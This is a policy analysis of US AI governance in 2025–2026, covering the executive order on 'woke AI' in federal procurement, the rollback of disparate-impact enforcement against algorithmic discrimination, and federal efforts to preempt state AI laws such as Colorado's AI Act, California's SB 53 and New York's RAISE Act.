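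The hardest cases are factual questions that have become political. If one party accepts that humans have caused most recent global warming and many people in the other deny it, a model can't give both positions equal support and also be accurate. The truth-seeking principle requires it to follow the evidence. OpenAI penalizes one-sided answers only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". That seems right, but somebody has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, and in a federal contract that could be the agency.

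Measurement can still be useful. If a model writes three detailed paragraphs for one party's health plan and a few bullet points for the other's, almost anyone would call that a fault, and testers can find it with little effort by using paired prompts. Agencies could reasonably ask vendors for several tests with different baselines and look into large gaps. The evidence doesn't support ending a contract because a model scored 89% on one test while a rival scored 96%.

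### Buyer or censor?

The First Amendment prevents the government from forcing private companies to change what they say for political reasons. Whether the order does this depends largely on whether the government is acting as a customer or a regulator.

Trump anticipated the objection, writing that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace" but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The government, like any customer, can choose what it buys, and developers may still sell any model they like to everyone else. If an agency hired a consultant to write neutral briefings, it could drop one who kept inserting political opinions, and an LLM that drafts the same briefings is doing a similar job. An agency chatbot's answers to citizens are also arguably the government's own speech.

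Supreme Court decisions offer this side some support. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court let the government fund family planning projects on condition that they did not counsel patients about abortion. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), it upheld a law requiring a federal arts agency to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding grants, and it tolerated more vagueness than it would in a criminal law. Those cases were about grants and subsidies, but their reasoning extends fairly naturally to purchases. It is also uncertain whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it did.

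Critics can answer that the order reaches beyond what agencies receive. Agencies must buy only LLMs "developed in accordance with" the principles, and a developer usually trains one expensive model for all its customers. If it changes the training to keep its federal contracts, every user gets the changed model. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down a rule that required groups to adopt a policy against prostitution to receive money for fighting AIDS. Under that ruling, the government may set the terms of a program it pays for but may not use the money to control speech outside that program.

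The order also singles out one side by naming DEI as a dogma and giving no conservative example. The Supreme Court has been hostile to the government favoring one side in private speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, it wrote that the government may not interfere with private speech to get the balance of views it prefers. The order's vague terms make this worse, because a vendor that doesn't know what counts as a dogma, and might have to pay for removing its model, has good reason to avoid anything that could offend the administration. The next administration could use the same power to define different dogmas.

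The strength of the censorship argument should depend heavily on how agencies enforce the order. If an agency asks for a neutral system prompt in its own copy of a model, it is acting as a customer, and the vendor can comply without changing anything for the public. This option is realistic because Hall found that a prompt can reduce slant. The censorship argument becomes much stronger if the agency rejects a model because of how the developer trained it for everyone, or because of answers it gives to other customers. Vought made the contracts easier to defend by leaving "such as DEI" out of his memo, but he could not remove the phrase from the order, and a court might consider both documents.

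### Neutral answers and fair decisions

Ideological bias slants what a model tells people, while algorithmic discrimination affects how a system treats them. If an agency uses an LLM to rank job applicants, a tester could look for discrimination by submitting identical resumes under names that suggest different races and comparing the rankings. Anthropic's method is similar, but the tester swaps the political side of a request instead of the name on a resume. A model could score 97% for political even-handedness and still rank Black applicants lower.

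Trump's definition of DEI includes "discrimination on the basis of race or sex", so an agency could cite the order when rejecting such a model. But neither of the principles that go into contracts mentions discrimination, and Vought's only example of a bias test concerns "politically-oriented topics". The order also covers only LLMs, which leaves out most older screening software, such as programs that only produce a credit or risk score.

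In many cases a developer can reduce both kinds of bias without conflict. Telling a model to ignore an applicant's name and sex makes its rankings fairer and promotes no ideology. Adjusting the results until each group does equally well is harder to defend. An agency might see that as manipulating racial representation, and a 1991 federal law already forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race or sex. The difficult cases lie in between, such as adding more examples of successful women to the training data because the original data came from a company that rarely hired women. Someone worried about discrimination would call this correcting the data, but someone reading the order strictly might say the model was "trained to prioritize DEI requirements", the phrase Trump used about Gemini.

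Conflict can also arise over what a model will explain. In 2019 researchers showed that a widely used health care program underestimated how sick Black patients were. It used past spending to predict medical need, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. A federal analyst who asks an LLM about this case needs to know about the unequal spending, which some researchers describe as systemic racism, a concept Trump listed as part of DEI. The order doesn't forbid a model from reporting what researchers found, and the truth-seeking principle arguably requires it to. But a nervous vendor might train its model to avoid the subject, making it less useful to officials looking for discrimination in their own systems.

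The Energy Department's approach avoids some of these problems. Its clause has a section titled "Ideological Neutrality and Non-Discrimination" and requires tests for both kinds of bias. Before buying an AI system, the department's staff must also assess how it could affect civil rights, which Trump's order does not mention.

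## The federal retreat from policing algorithmic discrimination

On April 23, 2025, three months before the order on "woke AI", Trump signed an order against disparate impact. Under this legal doctrine, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful, whatever the intent, if it harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. By late 2026, federal agencies had largely stopped enforcing the doctrine, and several had deleted it from their rules. But Congress hasn't repealed it, and private lawsuits over AI continue.

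### How disparate impact works

Suppose an employer uses a program to screen 100 men and 100 women, and the program passes 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's pass rate is 67% of the men's. The 1978 federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures treat a ratio below four-fifths (80%) as evidence of a possible problem. The program would have to pass 48 women to reach that ratio.

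The four-fifths guideline is only a rule of thumb, partly because it ignores sample size. If the program passed six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio would be the same, but chance alone would often produce a gap that large. With 100 people in each group, it would do so less than 1% of the time.

Even a large and reliable gap doesn't make the program unlawful. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, a disparate-impact case has up to three steps:

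1. The applicant shows that a particular practice, here the program, causes the disparity.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer proves this, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds, which excludes more women than men. A warehouse that handles 100-pound crates could probably justify the rule, but an accounting firm couldn't. Likewise, the employer with the screening program would have a good defense if the program predicted who would do the job well.

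Without disparate-impact liability, an applicant has to prove that someone treated them worse because of their race, sex or another protected trait. A biased manager may leave emails or witnesses, but a program trained on a company's past hires can learn to mark down graduates of women's colleges without anyone at the company intending or knowing it. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had found this fault in an experimental recruiting program and abandoned it. Software also makes disparities easier to measure, since a tester can run thousands of applications through the same program, and often easier to fix, since developers can compare several versions.

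### What Executive Order 14281 could change

Trump's order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025) set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order, which did not mention AI, directed all agencies to "deprioritize" enforcement of any law or regulation to the extent that it includes the doctrine. The Attorney General and other officials had 45 days to review pending investigations and lawsuits, and agencies had 90 days to review court settlements and injunctions already in force. The Attorney General also had to start repealing federal rules and look for grounds to override state laws.

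Officials must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", which limits what it can do. A president can decide which cases the government brings, withdraw its guidance, and have agencies rewrite their regulations through the usual procedures, but he can't repeal a statute, overrule the Supreme Court, or stop people from suing under a law that lets them. The order's effect in each area of law therefore depends on where the doctrine comes from.

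| Law | What it covers | Source of disparate-impact liability | Can private people sue over it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employment | The statute, explicitly since 1991 | Yes |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing, including mortgages | The statute, as the Supreme Court read it in 2015 | Yes |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit of all kinds | A regulation, and some courts' reading of the statute | In dispute |
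| Title VI | Programs that receive federal money | Agencies' regulations | No, since a Supreme Court decision in 2001 |

Trump could weaken the disparate-impact doctrine most under Title VI, where it existed only in regulations and only the government could enforce it, and least under Title VII, where Congress had written it into the statute.

### Employment

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal laws on job discrimination, began its retreat on AI before the order. In January 2025, days after Trump took office, it removed 2023 guidance that applied the four-fifths guideline to hiring software and warned employers they could be liable for a vendor's program. The removal did not change employers' legal duties. The agency has also eliminated the jobs of many statisticians and labor economists. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by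 a law firm that represents employers, calls these roles critical to cases about unintentional discrimination by AI.

On September 15, 2025, the EEOC told its field offices to close every pending charge based solely on disparate impact by the end of the month, with limited exceptions. Staff had until October 31 to send "right to sue" letters to the workers who had filed the charges, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). Workers have 90 days after receiving a letter to file a federal lawsuit. They must normally file a charge with the EEOC before suing, so the letters preserved their claims but left them to find their own lawyers and experts. On October 20, one worker sued the EEOC for closing her charge, Seyfarth reports.

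The administration next challenged the legal basis of disparate-impact doctrine. In February 2026, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department whether the commission's interpretation of Title VII was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) answered on June 9 that it was not. According to CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026), the opinion treats disparate impact as a tool "to smoke out intentional discrimination". Employers would need to show only that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and officials would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related.

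This reading would make disparate-impact liability nearly useless against AI. If a disparity matters only as evidence of hidden intent, it proves nothing when a program has picked up a bias nobody intended. Almost any vendor can also say that its screening program serves a valid business purpose. But the opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still be liable, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The firm expects employers to make the same arguments in court. They may have some success, since the opinion draws on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a recent Supreme Court decision that narrowed a similar kind of liability under the Voting Rights Act.

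The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive rules in the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths figure. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives target dates of November 2026 for the final action and January 2027 for it to take effect. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission sent the rescission to the White House for review. The commission doesn't appear to have issued it by early December.

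Rescinding the guidelines might not help employers much. The guidelines also describe how to show that a test is job-related, and courts have long accepted that method. National Law Review points out that rescission would remove this guidance on building a defense but leave the liability in place. An employer accused over an AI screening program would still have to justify it, with less certainty about what counts as proof.

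Two other changes affect the information that investigators and employers use. On July 21, 2026, the commission voted 2–1 to propose ending a 1966 requirement that companies with at least 100 employees report the race and sex of their workers by job category. It argued that the data are unnecessary for enforcement and that collecting them might encourage discrimination (Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). At that point, the proposal still needed public comment and a final rule. The workforce reports don't cover rejected applicants, so they can't show that a screening program is biased, but they can give an investigator a reason to investigate. In October the commission rescinded its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

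### Federally funded programs

Title VI forbids race discrimination by organizations that receive federal money, including many police departments, schools and hospitals. On December 9, 2025, the Justice Department issued a final rule removing disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding its own disparate impact provisions, and the Education Department followed in July.

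Suppose a school district uses software to predict which students will cause trouble, and the software wrongly flags Black students twice as often as white ones. Previously, the Education Department could investigate the district over that gap and ultimately threaten its funding. Now the department will treat the gap as discrimination only if it is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Parents can't bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VI themselves, so they have to prove intent unless a state law helps them.

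### Credit and housing

On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) went beyond declining to enforce the doctrine and published a final rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act stating that the act doesn't allow disparate-impact claims. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* says this is the first time the bureau has taken that position in the law's roughly 50 years. The CFPB adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed. The rule took effect on July 21.

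A lender that scores applicants for car loans with AI now has no duty under the federal credit regulation to avoid an unjustified racial disparity that it didn't intend. Mortgage lenders have less freedom because the Fair Housing Act also covers them. Courts may reject the CFPB's interpretation because, since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community development organizations sued to overturn the change (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

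In September 2025, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) told its staff to prioritize intentional discrimination and withdrew guidance that it considered inconsistent with the Fair Housing Act. On January 14, 2026, it proposed removing its 2013 disparate-impact regulations. HUD argued that courts, not an agency, should interpret disparate-impact liability, according to NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*. It seems that HUD had not issued a final rule by early December.

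In 2015 the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, so renters could still bring them without HUD's regulations. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* warns that these cases would become more complex and harder to win.

Housing discrimination is also becoming harder to track. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights group, has published annual figures since 1996. Its *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) says that HUD and the Justice Department refused for the first time to share their complaint data. NFHA combined the Justice Department's cases from a public website with those of local nonprofits and counted 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. The drop is poor evidence that discrimination fell, because attempts to defund the nonprofits had forced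 most of them to cut services.

### Private lawsuits and state enforcement

The best-known private case about AI hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that its screening software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). Workday denies that its software discriminates.

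The early rulings show why disparate impact matters in cases like this. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue, reasoning that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who used its software. In May 2025, less than a month after Trump's order, she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

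In June 2026, the court refused to dismiss further claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). These included disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's civil rights laws didn't apply. Judge Lin called that position "odd" (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). At this stage a judge decides only whether the claims could succeed if the alleged facts are true, so none of these rulings establishes that the software is biased.

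Private suits have also had some success in housing. In 2024 the tenant-screening company SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million to settle a suit by Massachusetts renters, who said its scores unfairly hurt Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing.

In both cases, the Biden administration had filed briefs supporting the plaintiffs. Future plaintiffs can't expect that help, and they may face Justice Department lawyers arguing the opposite. They also have less information than an agency would. A rejected applicant knows only about their own rejection, while the EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone files a lawsuit.

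States can fill part of the gap. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in areas including housing, lending and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it. The federal government has also challenged Colorado's law on AI discrimination.

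### Does the doctrine push employers toward quotas?

The administration's main argument is that the doctrine gives employers an incentive to treat applicants differently because of their race. An employer can't be sure that a court will accept its hiring test, and defending the test is expensive, so the safest course is to hire racial groups at equal rates. Trump wrote in the order that the doctrine "all but requires" employers to "engage in racial balancing" and therefore violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

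In at least some cases, the threat of a disparate-impact suit has pushed employers toward race-conscious decisions. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better and the city feared such a suit. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ricci v. DeStefano* that the city had illegally discriminated against the firefighters who would have been promoted. The mortgage lenders suing New Jersey say that the state's disparate-impact rule similarly pushes them toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

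But *Ricci* is one case, and Trump cited no figures on how often employers respond this way. He also overstated the law by claiming that "any differences in outcomes" can create a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination. A small gap in outcomes usually isn't enough to create a presumption, and an employer with a large gap can still win by showing that its test is job-related.

Civil rights groups reply that the doctrine helps uncover barriers that no one admits to. Their classic example is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court first recognized disparate impact. The company had kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. Since 1955 it had required a high school education for new hires in its other departments, and on the day Title VII took effect in 1965 it added two aptitude tests. These requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate than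 white applicants, yet white employees who had never met the requirements were doing the same jobs well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, so the requirements would have stood without the new doctrine.

There is also good evidence that hidden discrimination persists. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to large American companies and reported in 2022 that applicants with distinctively Black names heard back about two percentage points less often than those with white names. No individual applicant could have detected that gap. The study supports looking at outcomes, but it doesn't show that every unequal outcome comes from discrimination, since real applicants also differ in training and experience.

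For AI, the health care program that underestimated how sick Black patients were is stronger evidence, because its designers had no apparent wish to harm anyone. Researchers found the problem by comparing outcomes between groups. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted patients' health as well as their costs. This change reduced the measured bias by 84% without a racial quota.

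Suppose the vendor of the hiring program finds a second version that predicts job performance equally well and passes 50 women instead of 40, which raises the ratio to 0.83. The quota objection is weak here because every applicant faces the same test and the employer loses nothing. Someone who reads Trump's order strictly might still object that the vendor considered sex when choosing between versions. The objection is much stronger if the second version predicts performance less well and the employer adopts it only to avoid a lawsuit. But the statute already lets an employer reject an alternative that doesn't meet its needs.

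## The campaign to override state AI laws of both kinds

State legislatures were passing AI laws while federal agencies were dropping their own AI policies. Since 2025, the administration and its allies in Congress have tried to override many of these state laws, including laws against algorithmic discrimination and laws on the safety of frontier models. They have sought to do this through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

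### How preemption works

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can displace state laws by saying so in a statute. A court can also find that a federal statute displaces a state law by implication, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted. Agency regulations issued under a statute can also displace state law, but an executive order that only instructs federal officials cannot.

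This is awkward for an administration that has just cut back federal AI policy, because a state law can conflict only with an existing federal law. According to CNN (2025), the country had no comprehensive federal AI law. The states had nearly 100 AI laws and nearly 1,000 more proposed, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Many of these dealt with narrower problems, such as faked images and voices.

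There is a reasonable case for a single national standard. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for everyone, and small companies have the hardest time complying with many different laws. This argument is stronger for laws about how companies develop models than for laws about how a local employer or landlord uses them.

### The laws of Colorado, California and New York

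Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered "high-risk" systems used in decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The law presumed they had done so if they followed its specific provisions, according to a summary published by the Senate Commerce Committee. Before the act took effect, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers certain rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).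 It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden had used. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of serious dangers. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

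New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, days after Trump ordered a campaign against state AI laws. She had negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53. Both laws require large developers to publish safety plans, but the RAISE Act gives them less time to report a safety incident, 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the act, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. Like Colorado's new law, it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

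### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. It would have applied to safety laws like SB 53 because it included models, and to Colorado's act because it included decision systems. House negotiators limited the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce", which probably exempted rules on state governments' own use of AI, according to Tech Policy Press.

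Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, but Senate rules generally exclude provisions from such bills if they don't affect federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal broadband funding.

| Version | Length | Mechanism | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill (May 2025) | Ten years | A ban on enforcing state AI laws | Laws that make AI easier to deploy; general laws that treat AI like other technology |
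| Senate committee text (June 2025) | Ten years | A condition on $500 million in new broadband funding | Similar |
| Compromise between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn (late June 2025) | Five years | The same condition | Also child safety and people's voices and likenesses, if the law did not unduly burden AI |

Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted the last exception because her state's ELVIS Act forbids unauthorized AI imitations of people, which matters to Nashville's musicians. She abandoned the compromise within about a day and cosponsored an amendment with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, to remove the moratorium altogether. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 around 4:30 a.m. on July 1, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Trump signed the budget bill without the moratorium on July 4.

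The moratorium had more support than the 99-1 vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to strike it once he had lost. White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks had supported it, and it was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta (Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025)). Polis also supported it, although it would have blocked his own state's AI Act.

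### Why rival groups opposed it together

Groups that often disagreed about AI opposed the moratorium. AI safety groups such as Encode and the Future of Life Institute objected that it would have blocked SB 53, which California's legislature was still considering, and RAISE, which New York's legislature had just passed. Civil rights groups such as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights saw it as a threat to protections against biased hiring and lending, just as federal agencies were retreating from that work. Child-safety advocates, including Common Sense Media, wanted states to be free to regulate chatbots and sexual deepfakes.

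Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium. Republican opponents in Congress said it would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights (The Markup, 2025). Some also thought their own states had valuable AI laws, or objected to putting popular internet grants at risk (Axios, 2025). Forty state attorneys general and hundreds of state legislators also opposed the moratorium, according to EPIC.

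These groups could easily work together without giving anything up, because they all wanted states to be allowed to make AI laws and did not have to agree on what those laws should say. Staying united on a national AI law would be much harder, because they would have to agree on its contents.

The compromise with Blackburn could have split the coalition by exempting state laws on child safety and musicians' voices while still blocking those on catastrophic risk and discrimination. It failed in the Senate, but the administration later used a similar exemption.

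Republicans in Congress tried again that November to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They considered putting preemption in the annual defense bill but left it out, and Trump then acted without Congress.

### The December 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for "a minimally burdensome national standard" and tells officials to act against "onerous" state laws until one exists. It gave them several jobs:

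| What the order required | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| A Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 30 days | Created January 9, 2026 |
| A Commerce Department list of onerous state laws | March 11, 2026 | Not published by June |
| A notice denying some broadband money to states on that list | March 11, 2026 | Not published by June |
| An FTC statement on when federal law overrides state laws that alter "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 | Draft published July 1 |
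| A Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | Could not come due until Commerce published its list |
| A proposed law to preempt conflicting state laws | None | White House framework published in March 2026 |

The information about the Commerce Department comes from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. It found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline.

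The funding condition is legally weaker than it looks. It covers only "non-deployment funds", the part of the $42 billion broadband program that states don't need for building networks, and applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Congress sets the terms of federal grants, and the Senate had just voted 99 to 1 against tying broadband money to state AI laws. Trump also told agencies to consider requiring states to promise not to enforce their AI laws while receiving other grants. This went further than the AI Action Plan, which advised agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds. Even if the conditions are legally uncertain, the threat of losing money could discourage states that depend on federal grants from regulating AI.

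Trump exempted state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and the state's own use of AI, but not laws on discrimination or catastrophic risk. The exemptions apply only to the law that his advisers were to propose to Congress, so they don't stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

The order describes only one state law, Colorado's. A draft leaked in November also criticized California's law as based on speculation about catastrophic risk, but the final order omits that passage. The order's disclosure provisions still seem to target California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, because both laws rely mainly on requiring companies to publish and report information.

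### Could a ban on discrimination make AI give false answers?

According to the order, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. This is possible in principle. Suppose a lender's model labels applicants as either low risk, meaning 10% will fail to repay, or high risk, meaning 40% will. These percentages are the same for two groups of 1,000 applicants, so each label is equally reliable for both. But the model labels 200 people in the first group and 500 in the second as high risk.

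If the lender rejects everyone labeled high risk, it turns away 14% of the people in the first group who would have repaid (120 out of 840) and 40% of those in the second (300 out of 750). The lender could reduce this gap by labeling some high-risk applicants in the second group as low risk, but then the label would be less accurate for that group. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that a risk score can't be equally reliable for two groups and also make errors at the same rates for both, unless the groups have the same underlying rates or the model predicts perfectly.

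A law requiring equal error rates could therefore push a company toward false labels. Colorado's 2024 act required reasonable care against "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, not equal error rates. Trump's order leaves out the word "unlawful". Under the act, a lender could defend a differential impact if it had a sufficient business reason for it.

The lender also doesn't have to falsify its predictions to treat people differently. It could offer a high-risk applicant a smaller loan or ask for more evidence of income. The decision to lend to someone despite a predicted 40% chance of default isn't a factual claim, though the prediction is one and can be wrong.

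In other cases, reducing bias makes a model more accurate, as it did for the health care program that underestimated Black patients' needs. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* makes this point and accuses the FTC of treating every attempt to reduce bias as a loss of accuracy.

A more plausible version of Trump's worry is about incentives. In its complaint against Colorado, the Justice Department argued that companies afraid of liability would keep adjusting their systems until gaps between groups disappeared, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". Some companies might well do this, as New Haven did with its firefighters' exam. But Colorado's original act never took effect, so there is no evidence of how companies would have responded to it. The order presents a prediction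 about overcautious companies as though the law itself might require falsehoods.

### The FTC's attempt to turn the claim into law

In its draft statement of July 2026, the FTC tries to use the ban on deceptive business practices to give Trump's claim legal force. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC reasons that consumers expect an AI system to aim for accurate answers. A company that secretly trains it to pursue another goal, such as correcting "historical injustices" in the facts, may therefore be deceiving them, even if it did so to comply with a state law. The FTC concludes that federal law may override a state law that forces companies to do this. The theory covers deliberate steering, not ordinary AI mistakes.

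The word "secretly" is a problem for the preemption argument. A company that tells users it has adjusted a system to avoid unlawful discrimination can arguably obey both the state law and the federal ban on deception. Arnold & Porter thinks the FTC might then argue that laws like Colorado's still obstruct federal policy because they encourage changes that are hard to disclose fully. That would be a considerable stretch, since the federal statute mentions neither AI nor ideology.

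The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, argued that the policy would make the FTC a judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, in violation of the First Amendment, and that the agency can't preempt state laws that Congress has left in place. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) adds that the statement rests on a misunderstanding of how companies build AI systems. Developers always steer a model's answers toward goals such as politeness or caution, so there is no unsteered version whose accuracy the FTC could protect.

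The FTC doesn't appear to have adopted a final statement by early December. The draft says that Colorado's narrower replacement law raises similar concerns, because developers might still be liable for discrimination by their customers.

### The lawsuit against Colorado

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over the 2024 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company argued that the law would force it to abandon truth-seeking and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It made six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection.

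The Justice Department moved to join the case against Colorado's antidiscrimination law on April 24, the first time it had intervened in a challenge to a state AI regulation (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)). The judge allowed this the same day because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join important equal protection cases.

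The Justice Department argued that Colorado's act was itself discriminatory. In a press release, it objected to the duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact and to an exemption for efforts to increase "diversity" or "redress historic discrimination" (Justice Department, 2026). Harmeet Dhillon, who heads its Civil Rights Division, said that such laws make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

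The exemption is the best evidence for the department's case, since it treated some race-conscious uses of AI more favorably than others. But the act exempted only efforts to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants, such as advertising a job to people who rarely apply. It didn't require anyone to make such efforts or to favor anyone in the final decision.

The court hasn't decided who is right. On April 27, at all parties' request, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement of the law until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The parties had pointed out that Colorado might soon replace the law (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). The suspension also covers the replacement. xAI doesn't have to file its request until 28 days after Colorado finishes writing the rules for the new law, and the state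 scheduled a hearing on those rules for October 26 (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). In mid-November the docket still showed no request or ruling. The new law could therefore take effect in January while the state's attorney general is still unable to enforce it.

Colorado had been trying to weaken its act for two years, so the lawsuit doesn't fully explain the repeal. Polis asked for changes when he signed the act in 2024, and legislators delayed it in August 2025, before Trump's order (LexBlog). The replacement came from a task force of tech companies, business groups, labor organizations and progressive groups that began work late in 2025. Robert Rodriguez, a Democratic senator, called the result a bill "that nobody’s happy with, but everyone can live with" (ArcaMax). The act already had powerful opponents in Colorado, though federal pressure may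 have made a deal more urgent.

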